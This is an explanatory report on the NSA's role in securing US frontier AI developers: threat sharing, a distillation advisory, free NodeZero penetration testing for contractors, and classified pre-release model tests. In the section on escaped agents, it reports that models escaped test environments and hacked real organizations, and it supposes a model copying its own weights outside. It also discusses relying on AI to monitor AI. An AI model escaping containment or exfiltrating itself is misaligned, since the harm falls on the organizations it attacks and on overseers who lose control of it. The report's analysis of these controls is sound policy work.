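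The NSA sometimes investigates threats to companies' products itself, in addition to passing on tips. At a conference in September 2024, Jami Wise, deputy chief of the agency's China Strategy Center, said that the NSA had learned of hackers targeting a specific capability offered by one of its partner companies. The agency bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine while it worked with four companies to "try to mitigate" the threat. Her wording leaves some doubt about whether the effort succeeded, although The Washington Times presented it as a success. The NSA didn't need permission to examine the device because it was for sale, but it would need an invitation to examine a frontier AI developer's data center, which it cannot buy.

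### What is known about AI developers

In September 2024, Kristina Walter, who had taken over the Collaboration Center from Adamski that June, told The Washington Times that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "those big frontier companies". The NSA would tell them what it knew about nation-state attackers targeting or misusing AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity. Walter also intended to publish joint advisories with them. She would not name the companies, but said the choice depended on which would have the biggest impact on national security.

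The newspaper speculated, noting that Nakasone had joined OpenAI's board after leaving the NSA and that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were about to attend meetings with the secretary of state. Neither fact shows that a company was trading intelligence with the agency. Walter said her team had not dealt with Nakasone in his role on the board, and talking to diplomats is different from searching company logs on the NSA's behalf.

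The partners named in these accounts are security companies. At CrowdStrike's own conference, Adamski named the company as a partner, and Guerrero-Saade spoke openly about SentinelOne's work with the center. The NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships* page lists eight kinds of partner, such as cloud providers, internet service providers and incident response firms. The list doesn't include AI developers, although the agency says it is incomplete. Google could join as a cloud provider without anyone who secures its AI models speaking to the NSA.

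Developers have since reported foreign copying of their models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and Google described similar attempts against Gemini. So these developers keep the kind of records that sharing information with the NSA depends on. But these disclosures to Congress and the public don't show what, if anything, the developers told the AI Security Center.

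### The distillation advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models' abilities by training on their answers. They say the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but the agencies added company names and lists of the models each company is accused of copying.

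They also explained that the Chinese companies buy access through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When an American company blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. They also try to make a model write out its reasoning step by step, because the copy learns more from the reasoning than from answers alone. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

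An outsider cannot easily check these claims, and the dates in at least one are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies themselves say that R1 came out in early 2025. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, or have merged two lists. The central accusation doesn't depend on these dates, and the developers' disclosures support it.

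The evidence of state involvement is weaker. The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the government directed them. The advisory therefore describes campaigns by commercial rivals, perhaps tolerated by the government, and is a poor substitute for the guidance against theft by other states that section 6601 requires.

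The agencies recommend that American AI companies take three immediate steps:

- Watch for suspicious accounts, such as a new one that immediately reaches its maximum usage.
- Subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the copied material is worth less.
- Compare activity with other AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers, since a campaign that is spread across several of them may look innocent to each.

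In the second step, the developer would make its answers worse, for instance by reducing the depth of reasoning, without telling the account holder. This is risky for honest customers, because a business that sends millions of legitimate requests can look much like a distiller. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, so a developer first has to identify them.

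Comparing activity would require competitors to share information about their customers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies did not specify who would bring the companies together or what legal protection the companies would have. President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for an information-sharing center for AI security that might bring them together. The plan assigns the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber office to set up the center, but not the NSA. When Cybersecurity Dive reported on the project, a CISA official said there was no timeline.

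Walter had hoped to publish advisories with AI companies, but this one names only the three agencies as authors. The companies may still have helped. The lists of models are so detailed that they could well have come from developers' logs, though they could also have come from foreign intelligence.

The advice is useful against distillation but has little to do with the theft of weights. Distillers use the model as customers under false names, so they never need to reach the machines that store it. A developer could take all three steps without restricting which employees can copy the weights.

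The advisory doesn't help a customer choose between developers either. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, responded by suggesting that utilities ask AI vendors how they detect account abuse and data extraction. The agencies did not say which developers do this well, so the utilities will have only the vendors' own answers.

### Guidance on deployment, data and escaped agents

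The AI Security Center's first major publications were mostly for organizations that use AI. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which it published in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, is for organizations that run AI systems somebody else built. It recommends keeping model weights in an isolated and tightly restricted part of the network, which is also good advice for developers. The center's May 2025 guidance covers the data that organizations use to train and operate AI systems. It explains how to check where data came from and how to detect tampering, so it is more relevant to preventing sabotage of a model than theft.

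In October 2026, CAISI, the AI Security Center and CISA issued guidance for the developers themselves, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it came after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. The guidance's definition of an incident excludes cases in which an outside attacker tricked the developer's AI agent into misbehaving.

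Some of the precautions would still hinder a thief. The agencies advise developers to give each agent only the access its task requires and to send its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise paying "particular attention" to channels through which someone or something could copy the weights, and expecting agents to find and exploit any weakness in the surrounding systems. It is sensible to expect the same of human attackers.

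The agencies also advise developers to work with "independent external auditors and evaluators", but let the developers choose them. According to Johnson, critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR, and ask why the companies do not hire established security firms. The ninth of the ten practices is "Notify Government", but it is voluntary like the others, so the document would not oblige a developer to tell the NSA if a model copied its own weights to an outside server.

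The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems during tests. The same month, Chris Painter, president of the private research group METR, told Congress that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies had no inspection program through which they could have told Congress which companies were the exceptions.

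### Warnings compared with audits

Even an exchange about a single hacking group can leave the NSA unsure about a company's defenses. Suppose a developer receives the address of the group's server, searches its logs and replies that it found nothing. The group may never have attacked, or the developer may have deleted its older logs or never recorded activity on the relevant machines. The NSA would get the same answer in each case, and it has no right to inspect the logs. Partner companies can do what they want with the information they receive, as Walter said.

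The NSA has one source of evidence that doesn't depend on the company. In the 2022 review, Adamski said that the agency's foreign surveillance gives it feedback "directly from our adversaries". Hackers might complain to each other that they have lost access to a network, which would show that it was defended well, or discuss a model they have stolen, which would show that security had failed. But this only works for hackers whom the NSA can overhear, and their silence proves very little. The agency would also struggle to share such evidence with a customer or a regulator without exposing its source.

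Someone who mainly wants to keep the weights safe might not mind that this work produces no assessment. An audit describes a company's defenses against attackers in general over a few weeks. A warning about a live attack can identify the attacker and the way in while there is still time to act. RAND's study lists 38 ways to get at the weights, and a company that had blocked 37 of them could still lose its model through the last. For example, an auditor checking required controls could easily have missed the malware on the contractors' networks, because the addresses involved were not on any list of malicious sites.

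This is a good argument for warnings, but they have to arrive in time. A thief who has reached the right machines may need only minutes or hours to copy the weights, and the NSA needs hours, at best, to sanitize a lead. A warning is therefore most likely to prevent a theft if the NSA learns of the operation while the attackers are still preparing. The NSA may never learn of an employee whom a foreign intelligence officer recruited in person.

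The company also has to be able to use what it receives. Padraic O'Reilly, whose firm CyberSaint helps military contractors with security, told CyberScoop in 2022 that many of the smaller ones were not "mature enough" to benefit from the NSA's intelligence. Frontier AI developers have far more money and better engineers, but an audit would show whether a given developer records every access to its weights and whether its staff could search those records in an afternoon. A developer that did well on the audit would get more out of the NSA's warnings. A head of security who is short of time should still read the warning before the audit report, but a Pentagon official deciding whether to trust the company would learn almost nothing from knowing that the NSA had sent it a warning.

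## Free security services for defense contractors

The NSA sees more of a company's defenses through four free services that the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers defense contractors: a filter for malicious web addresses, a scan of the machines a company exposes to the internet, tailored threat intelligence, and automated attacks on the company's internal network. The Pentagon's chief information officer pays for them, an NSA official told ClearanceJobs, and commercial providers do much of the technical work. A company can take one service or all four. According to the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* page, enrolling sometimes takes less than 30 minutes.

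### The filter, the scan and the intelligence channel

To open a website, a computer looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back a numerical address. A company that joins the filtering service changes its network settings so that these lookups go to a commercial provider. The provider checks each name against commercial lists of malicious sites and a list from the NSA, and blocks the connection if it finds a match. The owner of a small manufacturer told the NSA that the setup took 15 minutes.

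The NSA also receives the lookup data and analyzes it for signs of nation-state attackers, which is how it found the malware on contractors' networks in 2022. The company gets dashboards and reports on what the filter blocked, according to Akamai's *GovShield for Protective DNS*, a brochure for one such filter. Lookup records can show which outside services a company's computers contact, but not what the computers send. The NSA might work out from a developer's records which cloud storage the developer's engineers use, but it could not tell how many of them can read the model weights.

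By November 2024 the filter had blocked malicious or suspicious activity 4 billion times, according to the NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024). About 140 million of those blocks, or 3.5%, came from indicators that the NSA had supplied. The share was far higher for a group of more than 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe, where the NSA's review of fiscal 2024 attributed 3.2 million of 3.4 million blocked threats to the agency's own indicators. The NSA's intelligence may matter more to companies that foreign governments are targeting, and a frontier AI developer could well be one. But a few infected computers that kept trying to reach the same address could also have produced much of the 3.4 million blocks.

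For the second service, the NSA lists the company's machines that anyone on the internet can reach, then uses commercial scanners to check them from the outside for known flaws and bad settings. The company presumably has nothing to install, since the scanners check only what it already exposes. Each customer gets a tailored report that ranks the problems by severity and by whether attackers are already exploiting them, according to DC3 (2024), the Defense Department's cybercrime center.

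The NSA can act quickly on what it finds. While helping more than 50 shipping, trucking and air transport companies that work for the military, it discovered that several were running software with known flaws that hackers were trying to exploit. It alerted the companies, which fixed the software within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

The third service is a version of the threat sharing the center does with larger partners. The NSA opens a secure channel to the company's analysts and sends them unpublished intelligence about threats to military contractors. The analysts can reply with questions and comments. Through this channel, the NSA learns only what the company decides to tell it.

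### Automated attacks inside the network

The fourth service, penetration testing, goes furthest into a company's systems. Testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. Skilled people usually do this by hand, and small contractors often cannot afford to hire them. The NSA's Continuous Autonomous Penetration Testing program gives contractors free use of NodeZero, a product from the security company Horizon3.ai that carries out the attacks automatically.

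Horizon3.ai enrolls the company and sets up its access to the testing software, NodeZero, and the company then launches its own tests. These can simulate an attack by an outsider, or by a malicious insider with or without a valid password. NodeZero looks for exposed passwords, insecure settings and unpatched flaws, and combines them to test how far an attacker could get. For instance, it might use a password left in a shared folder to get into one server, then find an administrator's password there that opens the rest. The company receives a ranked list of weaknesses with instructions for fixing them. After fixing a weakness, it can run the test again to check that the attack no longer works.

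During a test, the software may come across passwords, user names and sensitive files. Horizon3.ai's *Customer Data Handling Overview* (2025) describes how the company limits what it keeps from any customer's test. It runs each test from temporary infrastructure, which it takes down afterward, and deletes sensitive data within five business days. Only cleaned-up results remain in the customer's online portal. A few of its support staff and engineers can see test data if they have a business reason.

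The overview does not cover whether the NSA can open a contractor's results, but the agency evidently learns some of them. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Bailey Bickley, who leads the center's work on protecting defense contractors, described a test at a research company with several military contracts. Within five minutes, the software reached a file store with more than 3 million documents, some of them about nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reported the case, and Bickley did not name the company in either account. She may have heard the story from the company itself, so it does not prove that NSA staff routinely read the reports.

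### What the tests have found

The program began as a pilot in 2023, after a member of the center's staff contacted Horizon3.ai's chief executive, Snehal Antani, about his talk on automated attacks. The NSA offered the tests to small contractors, which ran them on their internal networks and then made repairs. In its fiscal 2024 review, the agency reported that participants had found more than 25,000 vulnerabilities and quickly fixed thousands of the serious ones. By August 2025 the program had served about 200 contractors. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they had run 20,000 hours of tests and fixed more than 70% of the 50,000 vulnerabilities they found.

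Antani said then that the program would grow to 1,000 contractors in 2025. Horizon3.ai's white paper *NodeZero Federal* (2026) put the number at just over 700 in May 2026, with more than 23,000 tests completed. The software had successfully exploited about 126,000 weaknesses:

| Severity | Weaknesses exploited | Weaknesses fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 29,000 | 15,000 | 52% |
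| High | 14,000 | 8,000 | 57% |
| Medium | 17,000 | 9,000 | 53% |
| Low | 66,000 | 23,000 | 35% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with another claim from the vendor. In *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*, on the vendor's site, Antani says that participants closed 71% of critical findings within 30 days. The share fixed within a month should not be much higher than the share fixed at all, so the two figures probably cover different periods or are based on different ways of counting findings. Horizon3.ai also sells the product to other government agencies, which gives it a reason to choose the more flattering number.

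Even by the lower figure, contractors repaired about 15,000 critical weaknesses that an attacker could have used. They might have found some of these without the program, and neither the NSA nor the vendor compares participants with similar companies that did not take part. But many participants have few IT staff and seem unlikely to have paid for dozens of tests a year.

Enrollment in the four services together reached 1,000 companies in fiscal 2024. That was at most 1% of military contractors, even by the review's count of more than 100,000, which is well below other estimates.

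### Whether frontier developers qualify

The NSA says a company needs "an active DoW contract (sub or prime) OR access to non-public, DoW information" to be eligible. DoW is the Department of War, or Defense Department, and "sub or prime" means that subcontractors qualify as well as companies that deal with the department directly. The written rule used to be stricter. The Department of Defense's *DoD DIB CSaaS* (2023), a summary of the services, required both a contract and access to non-public information. By November 2024, the NSA's rule required only one of the two.

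The change could matter to an AI developer that sells the military ordinary access to a chatbot but never receives the military's internal documents. Under the present wording, such a developer qualifies through its contract alone. The rule also sets no limit on company size, although the NSA describes the penetration tests as a service for small businesses. To apply, a company fills in the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services Contact Form*, stating whether it has an active contract or access to the department's information and giving the contract number if there is one. It then signs an agreement with the NSA.

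Four frontier developers met the rule in the summer of 2025. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to speed up the military's use of advanced AI (CDAO (2025) gives the ceiling but not the expected spending). The contracts were for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), so they would run until about July 2027 unless ended early. Meta was not among the four, so it would need another contract or access to non-public information to qualify.

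The NSA has also said that it counts such companies as defense contractors. In her talk at Black Hat, Bickley said the defense industrial base no longer consists of a handful of traditional arms makers. Her examples included AI companies whose models the military is adopting, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

It is less clear how much of a developer's network the services could cover. The NSA offers them to protect sensitive military information that contractors may have on their machines. A developer's training cluster may hold no such information, and the eligibility rule applies to companies, not particular systems. The NSA might agree to include the cluster, or it might object to spending Pentagon money on machines that do no Pentagon work.

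No frontier developer is publicly known to have enrolled. The participants that Horizon3.ai quotes by name include Modus Advanced and KVG, neither of which trains frontier models. The lack of known enrollments is weak evidence that developers have stayed away, because the NSA signs nondisclosure agreements with all its partners and does not publish a customer list. Developers may have little use for most of the services, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can buy a DNS filter and hire its own penetration testers. It would have most reason to want the NSA's intelligence, which it cannot buy.

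### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, one of the four developers, may since have lost its eligibility. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it more often gives to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defense contractors from freely using it in their work for the Pentagon.

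Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court delayed the effect of its ruling and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

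Anthropic's designation as a "supply-chain risk" arose from a dispute over how the military could use Claude, so it is not evidence that Anthropic protects its model weights worse than OpenAI or Google does. The Pentagon's continued use of a competitor's models also doesn't show that the competitor protects them well.

The NSA's eligibility rule does not mention supply-chain risks. Anthropic's eligibility depends on whether it still has an active contract, and it is unclear whether its July 2025 contract remains in force. It could also qualify as a subcontractor, but other companies have less reason to hire it for Pentagon work if they cannot use Claude on it. If Anthropic kept access to non-public military information, it would still meet the second condition. The NSA might still hesitate to give free help to a company that its own department had blacklisted.

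A weakness in using the contractor program to protect frontier AI is that eligibility depends on having a defense contract, not on how valuable a company's technology is to a thief. A developer with one of the world's most valuable models may not qualify, even though a company with a small contract and nothing worth stealing does. The Pentagon has stopped buying Claude, for example, but that gives foreign intelligence services no less reason to steal it.

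### Losing a contract under NSPM-11

Other developers could lose their contracts under NSPM-11 if they repeatedly act against its policies, so a single disagreement over a contract's terms should not be enough. This rule is separate from the designation of Anthropic.

Officials can grant one-year waivers, which may cover threat sharing and testing. The NSA might therefore continue to exchange intelligence with a developer, or test its models, after the military ended its other business with the company. A waiver would not automatically preserve access to the free services. After losing its last defense contract, a developer would have to show that it still had access to non-public military information, which it might have had to give up with the contract.

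The rule also affects developers that comply with it. If a company's access to the NSA's help depends on its contracts, it could lose that help because of a dispute over a different part of its military business. A cautious head of security would use the services to supplement the company's own defenses and not rely on them for anything essential.

### A developer that signs up for everything

Suppose that a frontier developer has a valid contract and enrolls in all four services, and the NSA agrees that they can cover its whole network. A foreign intelligence service wants its model weights. The NSA might learn of any plan to steal them by listening to the people involved, and it could then warn the developer through the intelligence channel. The other three services do not depend on that kind of luck, but they would catch only some of the ways in:

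| Route to the weights | Would the filter, scan or penetration test detect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A known flaw in an internet-facing server | They would, in most cases | The scan looks for such flaws |
| Malware that contacts a listed address | They would | The filter blocks the lookup and records it |
| Stolen credentials | They might | The test can find exposed passwords, but none of the three watches for a thief who logs in normally |
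| A bribed employee | They cannot | His access is legitimate |
| Tampered hardware | They cannot, as a rule | The scan and the test look for weak software, settings and passwords |
| A flaw in the cloud provider | They cannot, as a rule | The provider's internal systems are outside the developer's network |

The first two routes are worth blocking. Bickley said at Black Hat that Chinese hackers still prefer to break in through publicly known flaws that victims have not patched. But a well-run developer probably already patches its public servers quickly, and an intelligence service that badly wanted the weights would try the other routes.

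An attacker could buy an engineer's stolen password and log in to the developer's network. The scan would find nothing wrong with the login page if its software were up to date. The attacker could then copy the weights to storage rented from a large American cloud company. The filter would allow the lookup because thousands of legitimate businesses use the same domain name, and it would have no lookup to check if the attacker connected by numerical address.

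Running the penetration test beforehand could have prevented this theft. The software might have logged in as an ordinary engineer and shown that this account could reach the weights. The developer could then have restricted access, making the stolen password of little use. A test that simulates a malicious insider might reveal that 400 employees can copy the weights when only 20 need to. Limiting access to those 20 would make it harder for an attacker to find someone to bribe, although no test could show which of them had accepted money.

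All this assumes that the developer tests the right machines. The developer might leave out its training cluster for fear of interrupting an expensive training run, even though Horizon3.ai says its tests are safe on working systems. The vendor's total of 23,000 tests includes every test that covered at least one machine, so a developer could run 30 tests on its office network and truthfully say it takes part in an NSA penetration testing program.

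A good result on the right machines would still be limited evidence of a developer's security. Antani said that in his company's tests, NodeZero typically took 13 minutes to gain control of the system that manages a network's accounts. It mostly did so with passwords and settings that someone had left exposed. If it failed against a developer's network, that would suggest the developer could withstand the opportunistic hackers of RAND's SL2. It wouldn't show that the developer could do so against the state hackers of SL4 and SL5, who can prepare for months, use flaws that nobody else knows about and recruit people inside the company.

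The program is nonetheless the closest thing the NSA has to a test of a private company's network. The agency arranges the test, in which software attacks real systems and shows what it reached. The company decides when to run it and which machines to include, and receives the report. Participants do not have to tell the center even about an actual break-in, though their defense contracts may require them to report it elsewhere. A developer could show the Pentagon its results to prove that its defenses were good, but the Pentagon could not know whether the developer had withheld a worse report.

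## Classified tests of new AI models

The NSA's newest task in AI is to test companies' models, in contrast to the free penetration tests, which probe their networks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has the NSA director decide which new AI models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before almost anyone else. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) called this an "early look". The NSA can learn a lot about a model from these tests without learning whether its developer could stop a spy from copying it.

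### From the benchmark to early access

Section 3 of the order gave three officials 60 days to set up the program: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA. The program has four steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
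2. They set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

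Trusted partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before hackers have the same tool. The order mentions critical infrastructure, so a power company or a bank might qualify.

The tasks in the benchmark are secret. Public tests of hacking ability usually give a model some software with a hidden flaw, or a practice network to break into, and count how often it succeeds. The NSA could add tasks based on its experience of hacking foreign governments, which no university or private testing group could match.

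The third step is ambiguous. Officials must determine the threshold, and the NSA director makes "such a determination." Under a strict reading, the director decides only the threshold. DiMolfetta reads it to mean that the director also decides whether individual models meet it. That is probably right, since someone has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give its model to a few banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. An earlier, more demanding draft asked developers to share their models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

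Under its final clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking the order. But the clause limits only section 3 and does not affect other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

### Earlier tests of the same kind

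President Biden had given the AI Security Center a similar job in October 2024. His national security memorandum gave the center 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much AI models could help with offensive hacking. It did not create a special status for models that did well on the tests. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, and it is unclear how many models the center had tested by then.

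Most of the known testing took place at CAISI, which has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements, building on earlier partnerships, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five. In the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

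Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Experts from other agencies could join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The NSA therefore had a way to take part in tests of unreleased models before Executive Order 14409. The order added a threshold and gave the decision to the NSA's director. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the new program to resemble the evaluations already under way.

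CAISI has also looked for security problems in AI products, which is different from assessing a developer's own security. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025) reports that CAISI found security issues in the two companies' "advanced AI systems". Both companies then described improvements they had made. A developer could fix a serious flaw in a product, such as one that let a stranger take over a customer's AI agent, while leaving its model weights on a poorly guarded server.

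### Testing a model and testing its developer

The NSA's benchmark doesn't measure how well a developer protects its model's weights, because the test begins once the model is running in front of the examiners. Suppose one developer lets 20 employees read the weights and has an alarm that goes off at any attempt to copy them, while another lets 2,000 employees read the weights and keeps no log. If their models were equally capable, they would get the same score.

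The score still has some bearing on security, because a high one means that the model would be worth stealing and its developer needs better defenses. Tests without safeguards are particularly informative, because a thief could remove the safeguards and have much the same model that the examiners tested. These tests give a fair idea of the damage a theft could do, but not of its likelihood, which depends on locks, staff and access rules that the examiners have no reason to see.

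A model that is good at hacking is also a danger to the network it runs on. After the escapes of summer 2026, a developer might reasonably isolate its test machines if its model scored high on the NSA's tests. But the NSA would have assessed only the model, not the security of those machines.

### Who has to keep the model safe during the tests

When the government gets access to a covered model, the order requires it to meet conditions on secrecy, cybersecurity, insider risk, and the use and protection of the developer's intellectual property. These conditions seem meant to protect the developer from the government. A company that gives officials access to its most valuable property will want assurance that a careless analyst cannot leak it and that a spy inside an agency cannot copy it.

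How much protection the model needs depends on how the government accesses it. If examiners send requests to the developer's servers, the weights never leave the company, but its engineers could see the requests, including the classified tasks. The NSA therefore has a reason to want a copy on its own machines, or to insist that only cleared staff run the tests. Protection matters most if there is a copy on a government network, because it would give foreign intelligence services another set of weights to try to steal.

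The administration has not published the framework for implementing section 3, but journalists have learned some of its contents. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the phrase to mean the developer's staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the new model while the government reviewed it.

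If Nolan is right, the framework would go further than the order's text suggests by telling a developer how to handle its model on its own premises. Limiting who can use a model is a real security measure, and detailed logs would let an outsider check whether the company had complied, but neither account mentions anyone who would check. The limit would presumably also end with the review, while the weights stay valuable for months or years. If "employees" means government employees, which fits the order better, the rule does not concern the developer's defenses.

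### Whether a covered model leads to a check on its developer

There would be a good argument for such a check. The NSA director would have just decided that a model is unusually good at hacking, which would make a foreign government want it. At least one developer already bases its target security level on what its models can do. The government could do the same, for instance by examining whether the developer of any covered model had reached SL3.

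Nothing published suggests that the framework includes a security inspection of developers. Under section 3 of the order, a covered designation allows for early government access and the choice of trusted partners. The order's opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but section 3 does not provide for inspecting developers to carry out that policy. The framework could still include an inspection, since a voluntary arrangement can contain any condition that both sides accept. However, it is only seven pages long, so it has little room for a security standard unless it refers to another document.

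Such a check might also come late. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release. By then the weights would already have been on the developer's machines, perhaps for months. The order does let a developer ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so an earlier check would be possible if the developer asked.

The closest thing to a precedent is the government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 over its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, after export controls took the models off the market, officials "worked with the company to fortify security before making them available". Forlini does not say whether this meant protecting the weights or making the models harder to misuse. The work also predates the framework, so it is weak evidence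 of what a covered designation involves now.

### Access to use a model and access to test it

On 27 August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could refer to several arrangements. Kosiba had been talking about what the models can do for the NSA, so he may have meant mainly that the agency wanted to use them. He did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

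| What the NSA gets | What it does | What it learns about the developer's security |
|---|---|---|
| An account on the developer's online service | Uses the model as a customer | Almost nothing |
| A copy on a government network | Runs the model for its own work | How well the government guards that copy |
| A model before its release | Measures how well the model hacks | How much damage a thief could do with it |
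| Entry to the developer's data center | Tries to reach the weights | Whether a real attacker could steal them |

Kosiba's remark could cover any of the first three. Nothing in DiMolfetta's account suggests that he was asking for the fourth.

The NSA's work with Anthropic's Mythos belongs mostly in the first two rows. The New York Times reported in August that the agency was using versions of the model experimentally, under exceptions made despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to current and former officials, it used Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This tested the model to some extent, but the NSA was mainly trying it out as a tool. The agency can learn about a military network and about Mythos by running the model against the network, without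 asking who at Anthropic can copy the weights.

Anthropic's export-control dispute showed that the NSA has little control over even this kind of access. Parts of the agency temporarily lost the use of Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department decision.

The testing framework is also limited to closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Axios, the text includes a specific statement that there is no intention to restrict open models after their release. Officials were considering adding open models to the framework, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Nolan notes that the exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

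The exclusion matters less to the NSA than it might seem. Its experts can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, as CAISI did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Theft is also less of a concern once a developer has published the weights, although someone could still steal them before release or steal the training methods at any time.

### How far the program has got

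The White House declared the framework complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), officials presented the final text to a larger group of companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were relying on memory. A month later, sources told Axios that they still did not know how to tell whether a model was covered. One described the definition as "you know when you're making a new frontier model". The sources also did not know who would review the models.

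Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments as the defendants. The NSA is not among them, so the suit could succeed without producing the agency's own records of its tests.

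The administration refused to release any records on its framework for reviewing AI models before their release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the decision in early November, after a letter dated 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. One reason it gave was that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

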